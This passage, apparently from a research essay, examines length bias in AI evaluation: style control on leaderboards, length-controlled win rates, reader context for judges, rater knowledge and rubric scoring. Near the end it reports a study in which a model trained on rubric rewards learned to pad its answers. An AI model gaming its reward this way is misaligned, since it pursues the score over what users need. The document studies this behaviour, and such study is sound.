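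Length mattered far more than formatting. Its coefficient was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit is a standard deviation, an answer that is one unit longer than an otherwise equal rival would win 56% of the time. The correction moved some models a long way:

| Model | Original rank | Rank with length controlled | Rank with length and formatting controlled |
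|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 10 |

AlpacaEval estimates a separate length coefficient for each model, whereas Arena uses one for all of them. A shared coefficient is harder to distort, but it assumes that extra text is worth the same whichever model writes it. If most models pad their answers and one uses the extra length to explain, that model loses credit at a rate determined by the others' padding. LMSYS acknowledge that length may go with real quality. On a reasoning question, for example, writing out the steps could make an answer both longer and better. They planned randomised trials to separate the two effects. Arena, as the site is now called, later extended the method to sentiment and still described the analysis as observational.

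In 2026 Arena still publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records further corrections in May 2026, for voters' preference for the model on the left and for the advantage a model has when another from the same company wrote the earlier replies. For search, however, Arena made the uncorrected ranking the default in August 2025, after noticing that style affected search answers differently from ordinary chat answers. The value of extra text therefore seems to depend on the task, and using one coefficient for all chat questions may hide similar differences between readers.

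Other leaderboards use similar controls. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a ranking based on users' votes that controls for length, formatting and loading time. Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts scored by an LLM judge, added an optional style control, according to its project page (reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Arena-Hard-Auto*). EvalScope, a toolkit that runs the first version of the benchmark, doesn't support that option, so two published "Arena-Hard" scores may not be comparable.

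Researchers who use the newer Arena-Hard-v2 sometimes publish length next to the score. Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, trained GLM-4.7-Flash with and without a bonus for shorter answers among those that already scored well. It scored 59.3 on the hard prompts with the bonus and 60.2 without it. The bonus cut average length across the three benchmarks they used from 7,199 to 4,904 tokens. Publishing both score and length lets readers weigh length for themselves, but these token counts include the model's hidden reasoning, so they are a better measure of how much computation the model uses than of how much a user has to read.

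### When every longer answer is longer by the same amount

A regression can separate length from quality only if the two vary independently, and they don't in the earlier example of two worlds with the same votes. Suppose one model always writes B and its rival always writes S, so every comparison has the same 65-word gap. B wins 65% of the votes in both worlds. In world 1, that is the average of 80% where raters need the background and 50% where they don't. In world 2, B wins 65% whether or not raters need the background.

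AlpacaEval's formula wouldn't work as written here, because it divides by the standard deviation of the length gap, which is zero. If we give the gap a fixed value of 1 and set aside prompt difficulty, the regression has to satisfy

θ + φ = ln(0.65 / 0.35) = 0.62

where θ is the difference in model quality and φ is the effect of length. Every pair of numbers that adds up to 0.62 fits the votes equally well:

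| Model quality, θ | Length, φ | Predicted win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 0 | 65% | 65% |
| 0.31 | 0.31 | 65% | 58% |
| 0 | 0.62 | 65% | 50% |

A penalty on φ alone, like the one Dubois and colleagues added, would select the first row, and equal penalties on θ and φ would select the second. The analyst's penalty settings would determine the score, which would be the same in both worlds.

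The third row attributes the whole advantage to length. That is correct in world 2, but in world 1 it removes a real benefit, because B's lead came entirely from readers who needed the definition.

The prompt-difficulty term doesn't solve this, even if it perfectly identifies the prompts in world 1 that need background. The log odds of choosing B are 1.39 for those prompts and 0 for the others, an average of 0.69. If the analyst attributes that average to length and removes it, the log odds become 0.69 and −0.69, so B's estimated win rate is 67% where the background is needed and 33% where it isn't. The overall score is again 50%, and raters now appear to have disliked the background on the half of the prompts that didn't need it, when they were in fact indifferent.

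Real models vary the length of their answers, which gives the regression more variation to fit, but the result depends on the source of that variation. The table adds three kinds of variation to the example. When neither answer includes background and both are the same length, each wins half the time.

| How length varies | World 1: B's model wins when longer, when equal | World 2: B's model wins when longer, when equal | Length-controlled win rate in worlds 1 and 2 |
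|---|---|---|---|
| The model includes background in a random half of its answers | 65%, 50% | 65%, 50% | 50%, 50% |
| The model includes background only when the reader needs it | 80%, 50% | 65%, 50% | 50%, 50% |
| The model always includes background, and the rival pads a random half of its answers to the same length | 65%, 65% | 65%, 50% | 65%, 50% |

In the first two rows, the regression can now separate θ from φ, but it still can't distinguish the worlds, because length varies only when background does. The second row is the most worrying because a model that explains exactly when readers need it gets the same length-controlled score as a model that never explains anything.

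Only the third row gives different scores for the two worlds, because the padding changes the length gap while the background stays the same. Leaderboard data may contain some such variation, since models pad to different degrees, but nobody has made it independent of the questions. Even then, the raters of world 3, who like extra information whether or not they need it, would produce the same 65%.

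### Matching the length of the reference answer

Hu and colleagues divide an answer's quality into desirability and information mass. Their benchmark, AdapAlpaca, does not use the regression. They had GPT-4 write five reference answers to each AlpacaEval instruction, one in each 200-word range from 0 to 1,000 words. The judge compares a model's answer with the reference in the same range.

They then compared both AdapAlpaca and the length-controlled win rate with people's choices. GPT-4 had written the answers under three prompts. One asked for concise answers, one for detailed answers, and one, called Quality Enhancement, for detailed answers that were also relevant and logical.

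| Prompt | People, ordinary reference | Length-controlled win rate | People, matched reference | LLM judge, matched reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Quality Enhancement | 66.7% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

Hu and colleagues see the gaps between the first two columns, which average 16 points, as evidence that the length-controlled win rate is unreliable. But the first column comes from people comparing answers of different lengths, whereas the length-controlled score estimates the win rate at equal length. The third column is a fairer comparison, and the length-controlled score differs from it by about 6 points on average. That is still more than AdapAlpaca's gap of 1 point.

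With length controlled, answers written under the Quality Enhancement prompt scored no better than GPT-4's ordinary ones, yet people preferred them to references of similar length 59% of the time. The comparison isn't exact, because the similar-length references are different texts from the ordinary answers, but the correction seems to have removed credit for something people liked besides length.

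Matching answers by length also helps to show how much of a training gain depends on length. Hu and colleagues tested three sizes of the TÜLU 2 model before and after direct preference optimization, which trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. After training, the answers were 39% to 45% longer. Win rates rose by 4.7, 6.5 and 8.3 points on ordinary AlpacaEval, and by 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0 points on AdapAlpaca. About two thirds to five sixths of the improvement remained after matching.

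The references also have weaknesses. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that shortening or expanding a text to fit a range can change its quality, so a long answer may be compared with a reference that GPT-4 had to lengthen. The ranges are also wide. S, B and the padded answer P all fall within the first one, so AdapAlpaca wouldn't correct for the difference between them. At greater lengths, a model that gives an expert 500 words of unnecessary background is compared with a reference that may contain just as much. The judge has no shorter answer to prefer, so over-explaining may not lower the model's score.

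### Charging by the character

HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI released in April 2026, uses a simple deduction. It contains 525 tasks based on clinicians' conversations with ChatGPT, and a language model grades each answer against a rubric written by physicians. According to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a summary of OpenAI's paper for health professionals, answers lose 1.47 points on a 100-point scale for every 500 characters above 2,000:

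deduction = 1.47 × (characters − 2,000) / 500

An answer of 4,000 characters loses 1.47 × 4 = 5.88 points, so a raw score of 60 becomes 54.12.

OpenMFM give the rate without explaining it. In their summary, raising GPT-5.4's verbosity setting from low to medium added about 1,300 characters and 3.9 raw points, or 1.5 points per 500 characters. OpenAI may have chosen the rate to cancel the points a model gains by becoming more verbose, but the similarity between the two rates could also be a coincidence.

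If the rate does come from that comparison, the extra text earned rubric points. Some of it must therefore have contained information that physicians had asked for, unless the grader scored longer answers too generously. Cancelling the average gain would remove the incentive to be verbose, but also the average credit for that information.

Unlike a regression, a fixed length penalty doesn't have to infer the value of background from votes. The extra text in B is about 340 characters, so it would lose 1 point in an answer already above 2,000 characters. If the definition accounts for a tenth of the rubric's points, adding it gains 10 points and loses 1. If the rubric omits the definition, adding it only loses a point, the same as padding of that length. Adding needed background therefore raises the score only if the physicians thought to list it. In a short answer, neither background nor padding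 would be penalized under the rule as OpenMFM describes it.

Some versions of the adjustment may also reward brevity. LLMReference's *HealthBench* page, which tracks results on the original HealthBench, lists a GPT-5.6 model with an average answer of 1,764 characters and a raw score of 55.6. Every length-adjusted score on the page is at least 55.8, so the adjustment must have added points to this model's score.

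Whether a length adjustment only deducts points for long answers or also adds points for short ones matters for models that adapt their answers to the reader. Suppose one model always writes 2,000 characters, while another writes 1,000 when little explanation is needed and 3,000 when more is, equally often. With deductions only, the second model loses 2.94 points on half its answers, or 1.47 on average, even though both models average 2,000 characters. If short answers earn points at the same rate, the gains and losses cancel. The deduction-only rule therefore favours giving everyone the same medium-length answer, unless the longer explanations earn enough rubric points to offset the deductions.

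*InclusionMed* (2026), a comparison of 22 recent models on medical tasks, uses this adjustment. It scores eight answers to each HealthBench Professional task, adjusts all 4,200 grades for length before averaging them, and clips only the final average to the reporting range. A poor, long answer can therefore score below zero and pull down the average.

The results may show a conflict between completeness and brevity. Claude Opus 5.5 met 84.2% of the weighted criteria for completeness, compared with 73.9% for GPT-6 Astra, but GPT-6 Astra had the higher length-adjusted score in 9 of the 14 medical categories. Longer answers may have lowered Claude's scores, although GPT-6 Astra also did better on several other kinds of criteria, including communication and information gathering.

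### Ranking models or judging passages

Defenders of length control can reply that much of this criticism overlooks its purpose. A leaderboard is meant to rank models in a way developers can't easily manipulate, and it doesn't have to decide whether a nurse needs a particular definition. Dubois and colleagues note that users usually want to evaluate a model rather than the model together with its prompt. GPT-4 is the same model whether or not someone tells it to be verbose, so they want its score to stay close to 50%.

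On this view, even the Quality Enhancement result supports the length-controlled score. The prompt changed GPT-4's answers but not its abilities, so 49.4% is about right as a rating of the model. It is too low as a rating of the answers, because people preferred them even to references of similar length.

The reply is right about crude manipulation. Adding one sentence to the prompt raised GPT-4 Turbo's uncorrected win rate by 14 points, enough to change a ranking, and the correction cut that gain to less than 2 points. The closer agreement with Arena's votes also suggests the correction improved the order of the models. Neither finding depends on knowing what any particular reader needed.

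It is less convincing when models differ in how well they judge what to explain, since that is a real ability rather than a prompting trick. In the two-worlds example, a model that explained only when readers needed it scored no better than one that never explained. This ranking error may be small when one model is far more capable than another, but it could decide the order of two close competitors, or of two versions of the same model that differ mainly in how often they define their terms.

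The reply also doesn't cover training. Dubois and colleagues suggest that developers could use the correction in reinforcement learning from human feedback. A correction that removes credit for a needed definition would then train the model to leave the definition out.

It is better for a leaderboard to publish scores both with and without the correction, as Arena does, than to publish only one set. From a large gap, like Grok-2-mini's fall from 6th to 18th, a developer can learn that length and formatting are closely tied to the model's success, but not whether the extra text was useful. To find out, the developer could apply the removal test to a sample of the model's longer winning answers.

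## Telling the evaluator who the reader is

Even after votes are corrected for length, judges still have to guess who asked the question and why when they choose between S, the short hazard-ratio answer, and B, the one with background. Describing the reader alongside the question removes some of this guesswork and takes far less effort than a removal test.

### What fills the gap

A question seldom reveals how much the asker knows. Cao and Huang (2026), in *Clarify User Expertise*, had GPT-4o guess the asker's expertise from the question alone. It could choose one of five levels, from novice to expert, or "unknown", and it made each guess five times. On questions from one exam-style benchmark, it chose "unknown" 28% of the time, and agreement between the five runs was 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On questions from another, it chose "unknown" 83% of the time and agreement was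 0.31. Exam questions probably contain fewer clues than real messages do. But real messages can also mislead because, as Cao and Huang point out, anyone can paste a question full of jargon from the web.

Human raters who aren't told who the reader is can judge by their own knowledge, in which case a biostatistician will find the definition in B unnecessary. They can imagine an average reader, as some of the experts in Xu and colleagues' study did. Or they can rely on features such as length and layout, which they can assess without having a reader in mind.

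Evaluators who don't know who the reader is may also rely on a general impression. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) studied raters who read transcripts of other people's conversations with a recommender system. The raters scored separate qualities such as satisfaction, trust and rapport, but many of the scores reflected a single judgement of overall quality. If raters of AI answers do the same, they may also rate an answer as suiting the reader because it looks thorough.

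### Adding context to benchmark questions

In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when judges learn more about the user. They sampled 3,580 queries from five benchmark datasets, including Chatbot Arena and AlpacaEval. GPT-4o classed about 76% of them as open-ended, meaning many different detailed answers would be acceptable.

Three language models all classified 1,881 of the queries as needing more context. The researchers wrote this context as follow-up questions and answers. For "How do antibiotics work against bacteria?", one follow-up question was about the user's background in biology, with possible answers ranging from none to professional. Each query had about nine such questions, and GPT-4o picked one answer to each so that the answers described a consistent, invented user. Human checkers considered about 76% of the follow-up questions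 important.

The researchers compared three settings. In the first, neither the answering models nor the judges saw the context. In the second, only the judges saw it. In the third, both did. Three people judged each of 100 examples for three pairs of models in each setting, which makes 2,700 ratings. Five LLM judges also compared the answers. The table shows how often individual judges agreed with the majority, leaving out ties:

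| Models compared | Judges | No context | Context for judges only | Context for judges and models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | People | 70.7% | 75.0% | 76.0% |
| | LLMs | 68.0% | 78.3% | 74.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | People | 66.0% | 71.3% | 74.7% |
| | LLMs | 64.0% | 74.6% | 74.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | People | 71.3% | 74.0% | 74.3% |
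| | LLMs | 73.2% | 81.0% | 75.9% |

Agreement rose in every case. All the increases among LLM judges were statistically significant. Among human raters, only one of the six increases was significant, from 66.0% to 74.7%. A two-to-one vote counts as 67% agreement here, so the human raters still disagreed often.

The increase may have come partly from the procedure. People who were shown the context marked whether each answer met each requirement before giving an overall preference. The LLM judges were told to choose the answer that incorporated more of the context. Judges who work through the same checklist will tend to agree, even if the checklist leaves out something the reader needs. When one answer met more of the requirements than the other, agreement among people was 77% to 83%.

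With context, the share of judges' reasons based on surface features, such as style, tone, conciseness and length, also fell by 5 to 7 percentage points. Relevance, correctness, completeness and level of detail counted as content. The drop is weak evidence that length bias fell, because a rater who chose the longer answer and called it "more detailed" would have given a content reason. Following the context also counted as a content reason, and raters could hardly cite that when they had no context.

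### Which rankings changed

Malaviya and colleagues report that context can reverse the ranking of two models. Whether it did so depended on who was judging and on whether the answering models had the context too. Each cell gives the first model's wins and then the second's, as percentages, with ties making up the rest:

| Models compared | Judges | No context | Context for judges only | Context for judges and models |
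|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash | People | 40, 49 | 41, 51 | 53, 33 |
| | LLMs | 39, 53 | 54, 46 | 68, 32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B | People | 59, 38 | 46, 36 | 56, 24 |
| | LLMs | 47.4, 47.1 | 45, 55 | 75, 24 |
| Gemma 2 27B, Jamba 1.5 Large | People | 39, 54 | 37, 50 | 49, 34 |
| | LLMs | 55, 39 | 47, 53 | 64, 36 |

People preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o when neither they nor the models had context, and when only they had it. They preferred GPT-4o only when the models had the context too, which changed the answers being judged. Giving context to evaluators therefore can't alone explain the reversal, which probably reflects how well GPT-4o adapted its answers to the user. The results are also based on few examples. After the researchers dropped those without a majority, Gemini's lead without context was about 40 wins to 33, which could easily be chance.

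When only the evaluators had the context, the LLM judges reversed their ranking in all three pairs, while people didn't reverse theirs in any. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that LLM judges rely on explicit checks of the context, which magnifies small differences, while people more often call a tie if both answers fit well enough. Context doesn't always help LLM judges. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tested LLM judges of safety and found that extra information about the request consistently improved their accuracy on one dataset but had no significant effect on another.

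### The hazard-ratio answers with a stated reader

Stating the reader settles some comparisons between S, B and the padded answer P, but others never depended on it:

| Stated reader | S or B? | B or P? | S or P? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Can't tell | B | S |
| A nurse | Depends on the task and the trial | B | S |
| A nurse telling a patient what to expect, when most patients in the trial had the event | B | B | S |
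| A biostatistician checking a press release | S | Neither addition helps | S |

The short answer (S) is better than the padded one (P) for any plausible reader, because padding helps none of them. When the reader is unknown, the answer with background (B) is also better than P, because its extra text helps some people. The evaluator needs to know who the reader is only when choosing between S and B, and "a nurse" isn't enough information to settle that choice.

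Telling the evaluator who the reader is cannot make up for content that all the answers lack. For example, a biostatistician comparing two trials would need the list of adjusted variables, which none of the answers includes. A rater could still choose S for that reader because it wastes the least time, and the recorded vote would look like approval.

Stating the reader also lets developers test whether raters judge answers by the reader's need or by length. They could show S and B to two random groups of raters, telling one group that the reader is the nurse in the third row and the other that it is the biostatistician in the fourth. With the figures from the earlier two-worlds example, B would win 80% of votes for the nurse and 50% for the biostatistician if raters judge by need, but 65% for both if they judge by length. Both groups see the same question and answers, so these can't explain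 a difference in B's share of the votes. As before, adding P would help distinguish a preference for length from a preference for extra information.

Malaviya and colleagues' experiment can't answer this question, because each query had one invented user, described by several details at once. Some of those details could state how long or thorough the user wanted the answer to be. A rater who marks down a long answer because the user asked for a short one is following an instruction, not judging what the user needs to know.

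Even if real biostatisticians rated the answers themselves, their ratings might not reveal over-explaining. In *Know Your Audience*, readers who knew the topic and skipped parts of the simple summaries still rated them as highly as the complex ones. Recording what readers skip might be more informative than asking them for a score.

### The reader that models assume

When nobody specifies who the reader is, the answering model has to guess too. To examine these guesses, Malaviya and colleagues had GPT-4o answer questions without any context, then had Gemini 1.5 Pro rate from 1 to 5 how relevant each answer would be to different users. The answers suited people with a basic understanding of the topic better than experts, for whom they lacked technical depth.

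In a second test, GPT-4o received one detail about the user at a time, such as "complete beginner" or "expert", and adapted its answer. Gemini rated how well each version suited its user, and the researchers measured the gap between the highest and lowest ratings. If an attribute had five levels rated 5, 5, 3, 3 and 2, the gap would be 3. Length and level of detail were among the attributes with the largest gaps, along with gender and age. The researchers note that answers were often too simple or too verbose for the user.

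Both findings depend on an LLM judge and on models from 2024. Gemini's ratings of the default answers had correlations with people's ratings ranging from 0.28 to 0.65 for age, culture and economic situation. The researchers did not make this comparison for expertise, the attribute that matters most for background.

Later work with human readers partly supports the first finding. Joshi, He and colleagues (2025), in *ELI-Why*, had GPT-4 answer "why" questions for readers with an elementary, high-school or graduate education. People who didn't know the intended level then judged which readers each explanation suited. Their judgments matched the intended level only about 50% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, and most of the explanations seemed to be for high-school readers. When the researchers instead chose explanations for each level from websites, the judgments matched 79% of the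 time.

Joshi and colleagues also place GPT-4's default explanations at high-school level, though their measurements are more mixed. The default explanations averaged 5.1 sentences, closer to the 4.6 for elementary readers than to the 7.1 for high-school readers, but they had about the same share of uncommon words as the high-school versions. A beginner would therefore have got fairly difficult words with little room to explain them.

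Graduate-level explanations also served experts poorly. In a second study, people with different levels of education judged whether an explanation taught them a new concept connected to something they knew. Physics graduates said the graduate-level explanation did this on only 19% of questions. Some of them may have already known the answer, but across all groups, explanations from websites were informative about 20% more often in relative terms.

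The second finding, about adaptation, looks different in newer models. Panigrahi and August (2026), in *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, tested GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, among others. Each model answered 98 scientific questions at five levels, from college student to senior researcher. DeepSeek-V3.1 made the answer longer at every step up for 97 of the 98 questions. Other changes were far less reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on jargon, measured as the share of unfamiliar words, but it raised this share at every step for only 46% of questions. It raised the number of separate facts at every step for 33%. If each of the four steps were a coin flip, all four would be increases 6% of the time, so the model was clearly adapting, but not consistently.

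These models could adjust length, but they did so in a direction that may not suit an expert. A senior researcher may want more technical detail but needs fewer definitions. In one example from Claude Sonnet 4.5, the version for a more senior reader was longer but contained less jargon and less information. The researchers attribute such cases to text that simplifies by elaborating, which a biostatistician wouldn't need. A judge who knew only that the reader was an expert, and took length as a sign of depth, could still reward the longer version.

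### Can an expert judge what a novice lacks?

Raters who are told that the reader is a novice may still not know what a novice knows. People who know a fact tend to overestimate how many others know it, a bias psychologists call the curse of knowledge. The review *Political polarization* describes studies in which doctors overestimated patients' medical knowledge and lawyers overestimated what jurors knew about memory.

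*The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge* (Tullis and Feder, 2022) measured how the error changes as people learn. In the first experiment, 131 students answered 40 trivia questions, saw the correct answers, and estimated what percentage of other students would know each one without studying it. They repeated this twice with the same questions. By the third round, they answered 88% correctly, up from 43%, and their average overestimate had grown from 9 to 12 percentage points. They also became slightly worse at telling easy questions from hard ones, with the correlation between their estimates and the actual difficulty falling from 0.55 to 0.49.

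A 12-point error could change whether an answer includes a definition. Suppose a developer wants answers to define any term that fewer than 60% of nurses know. If 50% know what "hazard" means, the answer should define it. A rater who overestimates by 12 points would put the figure at 62% and leave the definition out.

This doesn't mean developers should use raters who know nothing about the subject. In a second experiment, students never saw the answers to half the questions. Their estimates for those questions were about right on average, but they were worse at telling which ones were hard. A biostatistician may overestimate how many nurses understand "hazard" but still be better than a layperson at recognizing that it needs more explanation than "control group".

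Asking experts to put themselves in the novice's place probably won't solve the problem. Tullis and Feder cite earlier studies in which warnings, instructions to consider the other person's perspective, and financial incentives all failed to reduce the bias. In their fourth experiment, some of the 352 students made their estimates before trying to answer the questions. These students relied less on their own knowledge but were no better at telling easy questions from hard ones. Tullis and Feder conclude that people struggle to tell them apart mainly because they lack good evidence about others, rather than because they rely too much on themselves.

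Raters may not notice the problem. In *Misperceiving the value of information in predicting the performance of others*, Loewenstein, Moore and Weber (2006) found that people valued extra information when predicting how uninformed people would perform, even when having it reduced their own earnings.

If the problem is a lack of evidence, a description such as "a nurse who understands risk ratios but has never seen a hazard ratio" should help a rater more than "a nurse". Tullis and Feder cite studies in which people made better predictions once they had informative cues about a particular person. The developer still has to find out what the reader knows, and one option is to ask. Cao and Huang built a system that questions users about their knowledge before answering. It asked an average of 1.2 questions and estimated users' expertise almost three times as accurately as existing methods.

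Length bias can partly offset the curse of knowledge here. Suppose 100 experts choose between S and the longer B, which includes a definition the nurse needs, and 30 wrongly assume that the nurse already knows it. If length sways half of those 30, B gets 85 votes. Without length bias, B would get only 70, even though it is the answer the nurse needs. This offset may partly explain why experts in earlier studies still leaned toward longer answers, but those studies didn't measure either error separately.

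LLM judges have a similar problem. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, asked more than 20 models how difficult exam questions would be for students. The estimates had an average correlation of 0.28 with real students' results, and only 0.13 for medical licensing questions. The models tended to overestimate the students. Telling them to answer as weak students typically changed their accuracy by less than one percentage point. GPT-5 still got 93.9% of the medical questions right, compared with 94.6% normally. But averaging GPT-5's difficulty estimates across several imagined levels of ability raised their correlation with the real results from 0.34 to 0.47. Telling an LLM judge that the reader is a novice therefore gives it relevant information, but it may still misjudge which words the novice will find difficult.

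High ratings can also fail to predict learning. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), explanations that LLM judges rated highly gave learners no advantage over working alone. Experts' short explanations, which focused on the central rule, did help learners who started out stronger. The paper attributes the mismatch to rating criteria that did not penalise unnecessary complexity. These comparisons were exploratory, but they suggest that a judge needs to know how much is too much for the reader, as well as who the reader is.

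Testing readers avoids guessing what they know. *KnowledgeGain* (2026) evaluates science news by what readers learn from it. Some of its readers are simulated. One is instructed to use only the most common everyday facts, and Li and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that a model can stay within such limits. But the paper also includes a study with people. In the paper's examples, the weaker articles were often on topic but omitted a key relation or stated it imprecisely, so a reader would struggle to answer a question about it. An expert rater could easily fill in an omitted relation without noticing it was missing.

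## Listing the content an answer needs

An expert judge is less likely to overlook a missing definition if that definition is on a list of what the answer must contain. Checking answers against a list also makes it harder for a long answer to score well just by looking thorough. Researchers were scoring answers this way about twenty years ago, well before developers trained chatbots on people's votes.

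### Vital facts and a length allowance

*Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* (Voorhees, 2003) describes the pilot of a scoring method later adopted by TREC, a series of evaluations of search and question-answering systems. For each question, an assessor listed relevant facts, called nuggets, and marked each one as either vital, meaning that any good answer had to include it, or merely acceptable. For "Who is Christopher Reeve?", it was vital to say that he was an actor and acceptable to mention his autobiography.

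An answer loses credit for leaving out a vital fact or including material that isn't on the list, while an acceptable fact makes no difference. Unlisted material was hard to measure because assessors found it impractical to count every fact in a response. But if it were ignored, a system could get a perfect score by returning every document it had, so Voorhees used length as a rough substitute. Each listed fact in an answer adds 100 characters, not counting spaces, to the answer's length allowance, and text beyond that allowance lowers the score.

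Lin and Demner-Fushman (2005), in *Automatically Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions*, give the official formulas, which simplify to

recall = r / R

allowance = 100 × (r + a)

precision = 1 if the answer is shorter than its allowance, and otherwise allowance / length

F = (β² + 1) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

Here r is the number of vital facts in the answer, R the number of vital facts on the list, and a the number of acceptable facts in the answer. F is the final score, and β sets how much more recall counts than precision. TREC used a β of 5 in 2003 and 3 in 2004.

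Suppose the list for the hazard-ratio question has four facts:

1. Events occurred at a 20% lower rate in the treatment group.
2. The hazard is the rate at a given moment among patients who have not yet had the event.
3. A ratio of 0.8 does not mean that 20% fewer patients had the event.
4. A single ratio assumes that the ratio stayed the same throughout the trial.

The short answer S has 104 characters without spaces, the answer with background B has 376, and the padded answer P has 451. B contains all four facts, and S and P contain only the first. P states it twice, but a repeated fact counts once. For a nurse who has to explain a trial with many events, the first three facts might be vital and the fourth acceptable. With β at 3, S then scores

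recall = 1/3 = 0.333

precision = 100/104 = 0.962

F = 10 × 0.962 × 0.333 / (9 × 0.962 + 0.333) = 0.36

The table adds the other answers and two possible lists for a biostatistician:

| List | S | B | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse: facts 1 to 3 vital, fact 4 acceptable | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Biostatistician: fact 1 vital, the others acceptable | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| Biostatistician: fact 1 vital, the others not listed | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.74 |

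The same 272 characters of background give B full marks on the nurse's list but lower its score by about a fifth on the biostatistician's stricter list. A correction based only on length can't produce both results. In the middle row, there is no penalty for the background, so a system would have no reason to leave it out for an expert.

How much B loses in the last row depends on β. B would score 0.90 with β at 5 and 0.42 with β at 1. Voorhees calls the choice of 5 arbitrary, and that choice affected the pilot's results. The system that ranked first with β at 5 wrote responses averaging 936 characters. When Voorhees gave precision more weight, a system averaging 165 characters rose from fourth place to first.

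The labels matter even more, and Lin and Demner-Fushman found no workable rule for assigning them. For "What is the Cassini space probe?", the assessor marked the probe's 32 kilograms of plutonium as vital and NASA's responsibility for the orbiter as only acceptable. Lin and Demner-Fushman disagreed with many of the labels on that list. To test how much such disagreements could matter, they randomly reassigned the labels in the 2004 evaluation 1,000 times and rescored the systems. The labels alone could decide the winner, since one system came first in 511 trials and another in 463.

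Random labels probably exaggerate how much real assessors disagree. In the pilot, two assessors made separate lists for each question, and the resulting rankings of eight systems differed only in the order of two with very similar scores. But both assessors were judging for a general reader. In *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track*, Voorhees describes this imagined questioner as an adult native speaker of English and an "average" reader of American newspapers. Assessors who agree about what that reader needs might still disagree about what a nurse needs.

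### Background an answer can lose

In *How Do We Answer Complex Questions*, Xu, Li and Choi (2022) developed labels for the function of each sentence in a long answer. Unlike a list of facts, which fits only one question, these labels fit any question. A sentence can give the main answer, explain it further, offer an example, outline how the answer is organised, or provide auxiliary information. A sixth label covers everything else, such as pointers to other sources.

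Auxiliary information is related to the topic, but the question didn't ask for it. It includes background the writer thought would help and content that goes beyond the question. It made up 18% of sentences in answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations and 26% in answers that trained writers had researched for the WebGPT project. The figure was 39% in Wikipedia passages, which were not written to answer the question.

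Xu and colleagues note that removing auxiliary information leaves the answer intact, but the reader may still need that information. In one of their examples, someone asks why it is better to clone a computer drive than to copy its files. The person answering first explains, as background, that installing an operating system creates a master file table and something else the system needs, then warns that copying files "doesn't copy either of these". Without the background, a beginner wouldn't know what "these" refers to.

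The labels therefore help to locate background, but they don't show whether a particular reader needs it. The annotators, who were linguistics students, also disagreed about which sentences were background. When one called a sentence auxiliary, another called it part of the answer about 30% of the time. The researchers attribute this to the subjectivity of judging what information is necessary.

*Concise Answers to Complex Questions* (Potluri, Xu and Choi, 2023) tested how much of a long answer could be cut. Crowd workers selected the sentences that directly addressed the question, which came to about a third of the original length. The researchers compared four kinds of short version for 175 answers: the selected sentences alone, the same sentences edited to make sense on their own, and summaries by two language models. Raters first saw a short version with the question and judged whether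 the version was fluent and answered the question adequately. They then saw the full answer and judged whether the short version was faithful to it.

Of the 168 answers that were adequate at full length, 160 (95%) had at least one short version that met all three requirements. This suggests that most of these answers contained a lot of text the raters didn't need. But an answer counted as a success if any of its four short versions worked, and each method alone succeeded only 60% to 67% of the time. A system that had to choose one short version in advance would have failed much more often than 5% of the time.

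Some of the failures came from small omissions. In an answer about car sickness, the selected sentence said that "these parts" send conflicting information to the brain. Raters found it only partially adequate. Replacing "these parts" with "the eyes, ears, and muscles" made it fully adequate. Potluri and colleagues examined 60 fluent short versions that fell short of an adequate original. About 60% needed a few more sentences, often because the answer had several parts. A few could have misled readers because they left out a disclaimer or counterexample.

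This experiment is close to a removal test, but it measured raters' opinions of an answer rather than what they could do with it. The researchers mention that people who know a subject don't need its background explained, but they didn't compare raters with different levels of knowledge.

### When the list becomes a reward

Developers now use rubrics like these to train models as well as evaluate them. A language model checks an answer against each criterion, and the reward is usually the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. Unlike a preference vote, this method shows which content earned the reward, but it can still encourage longer answers.

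A rubric that lists the content an answer needs can favour longer answers, because most of its criteria are met by including something. Suppose a rubric has 20 such criteria, each worth 5 points, and an extra sentence has a 10% chance of meeting one more. Adding the sentence raises the expected reward by half a point, and it can't lower the reward unless another criterion penalises unnecessary text. If that criterion is also worth 5 points, the sentence still raises the expected reward as long as it has less than a 10% chance of making the answer fail it. Once the answer has failed that criterion, adding more unnecessary text doesn't lower the reward any further.

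In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (May 2026) found that answers grew longer under such a reward. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on medical questions with an accurate model checking the criteria, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. They divided the criteria into those that reward presence, such as listing three symptoms, and those that reward absence, such as containing no incorrect medical statements.

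| Criteria | Share of rubric weight | Met before training | Met after training | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
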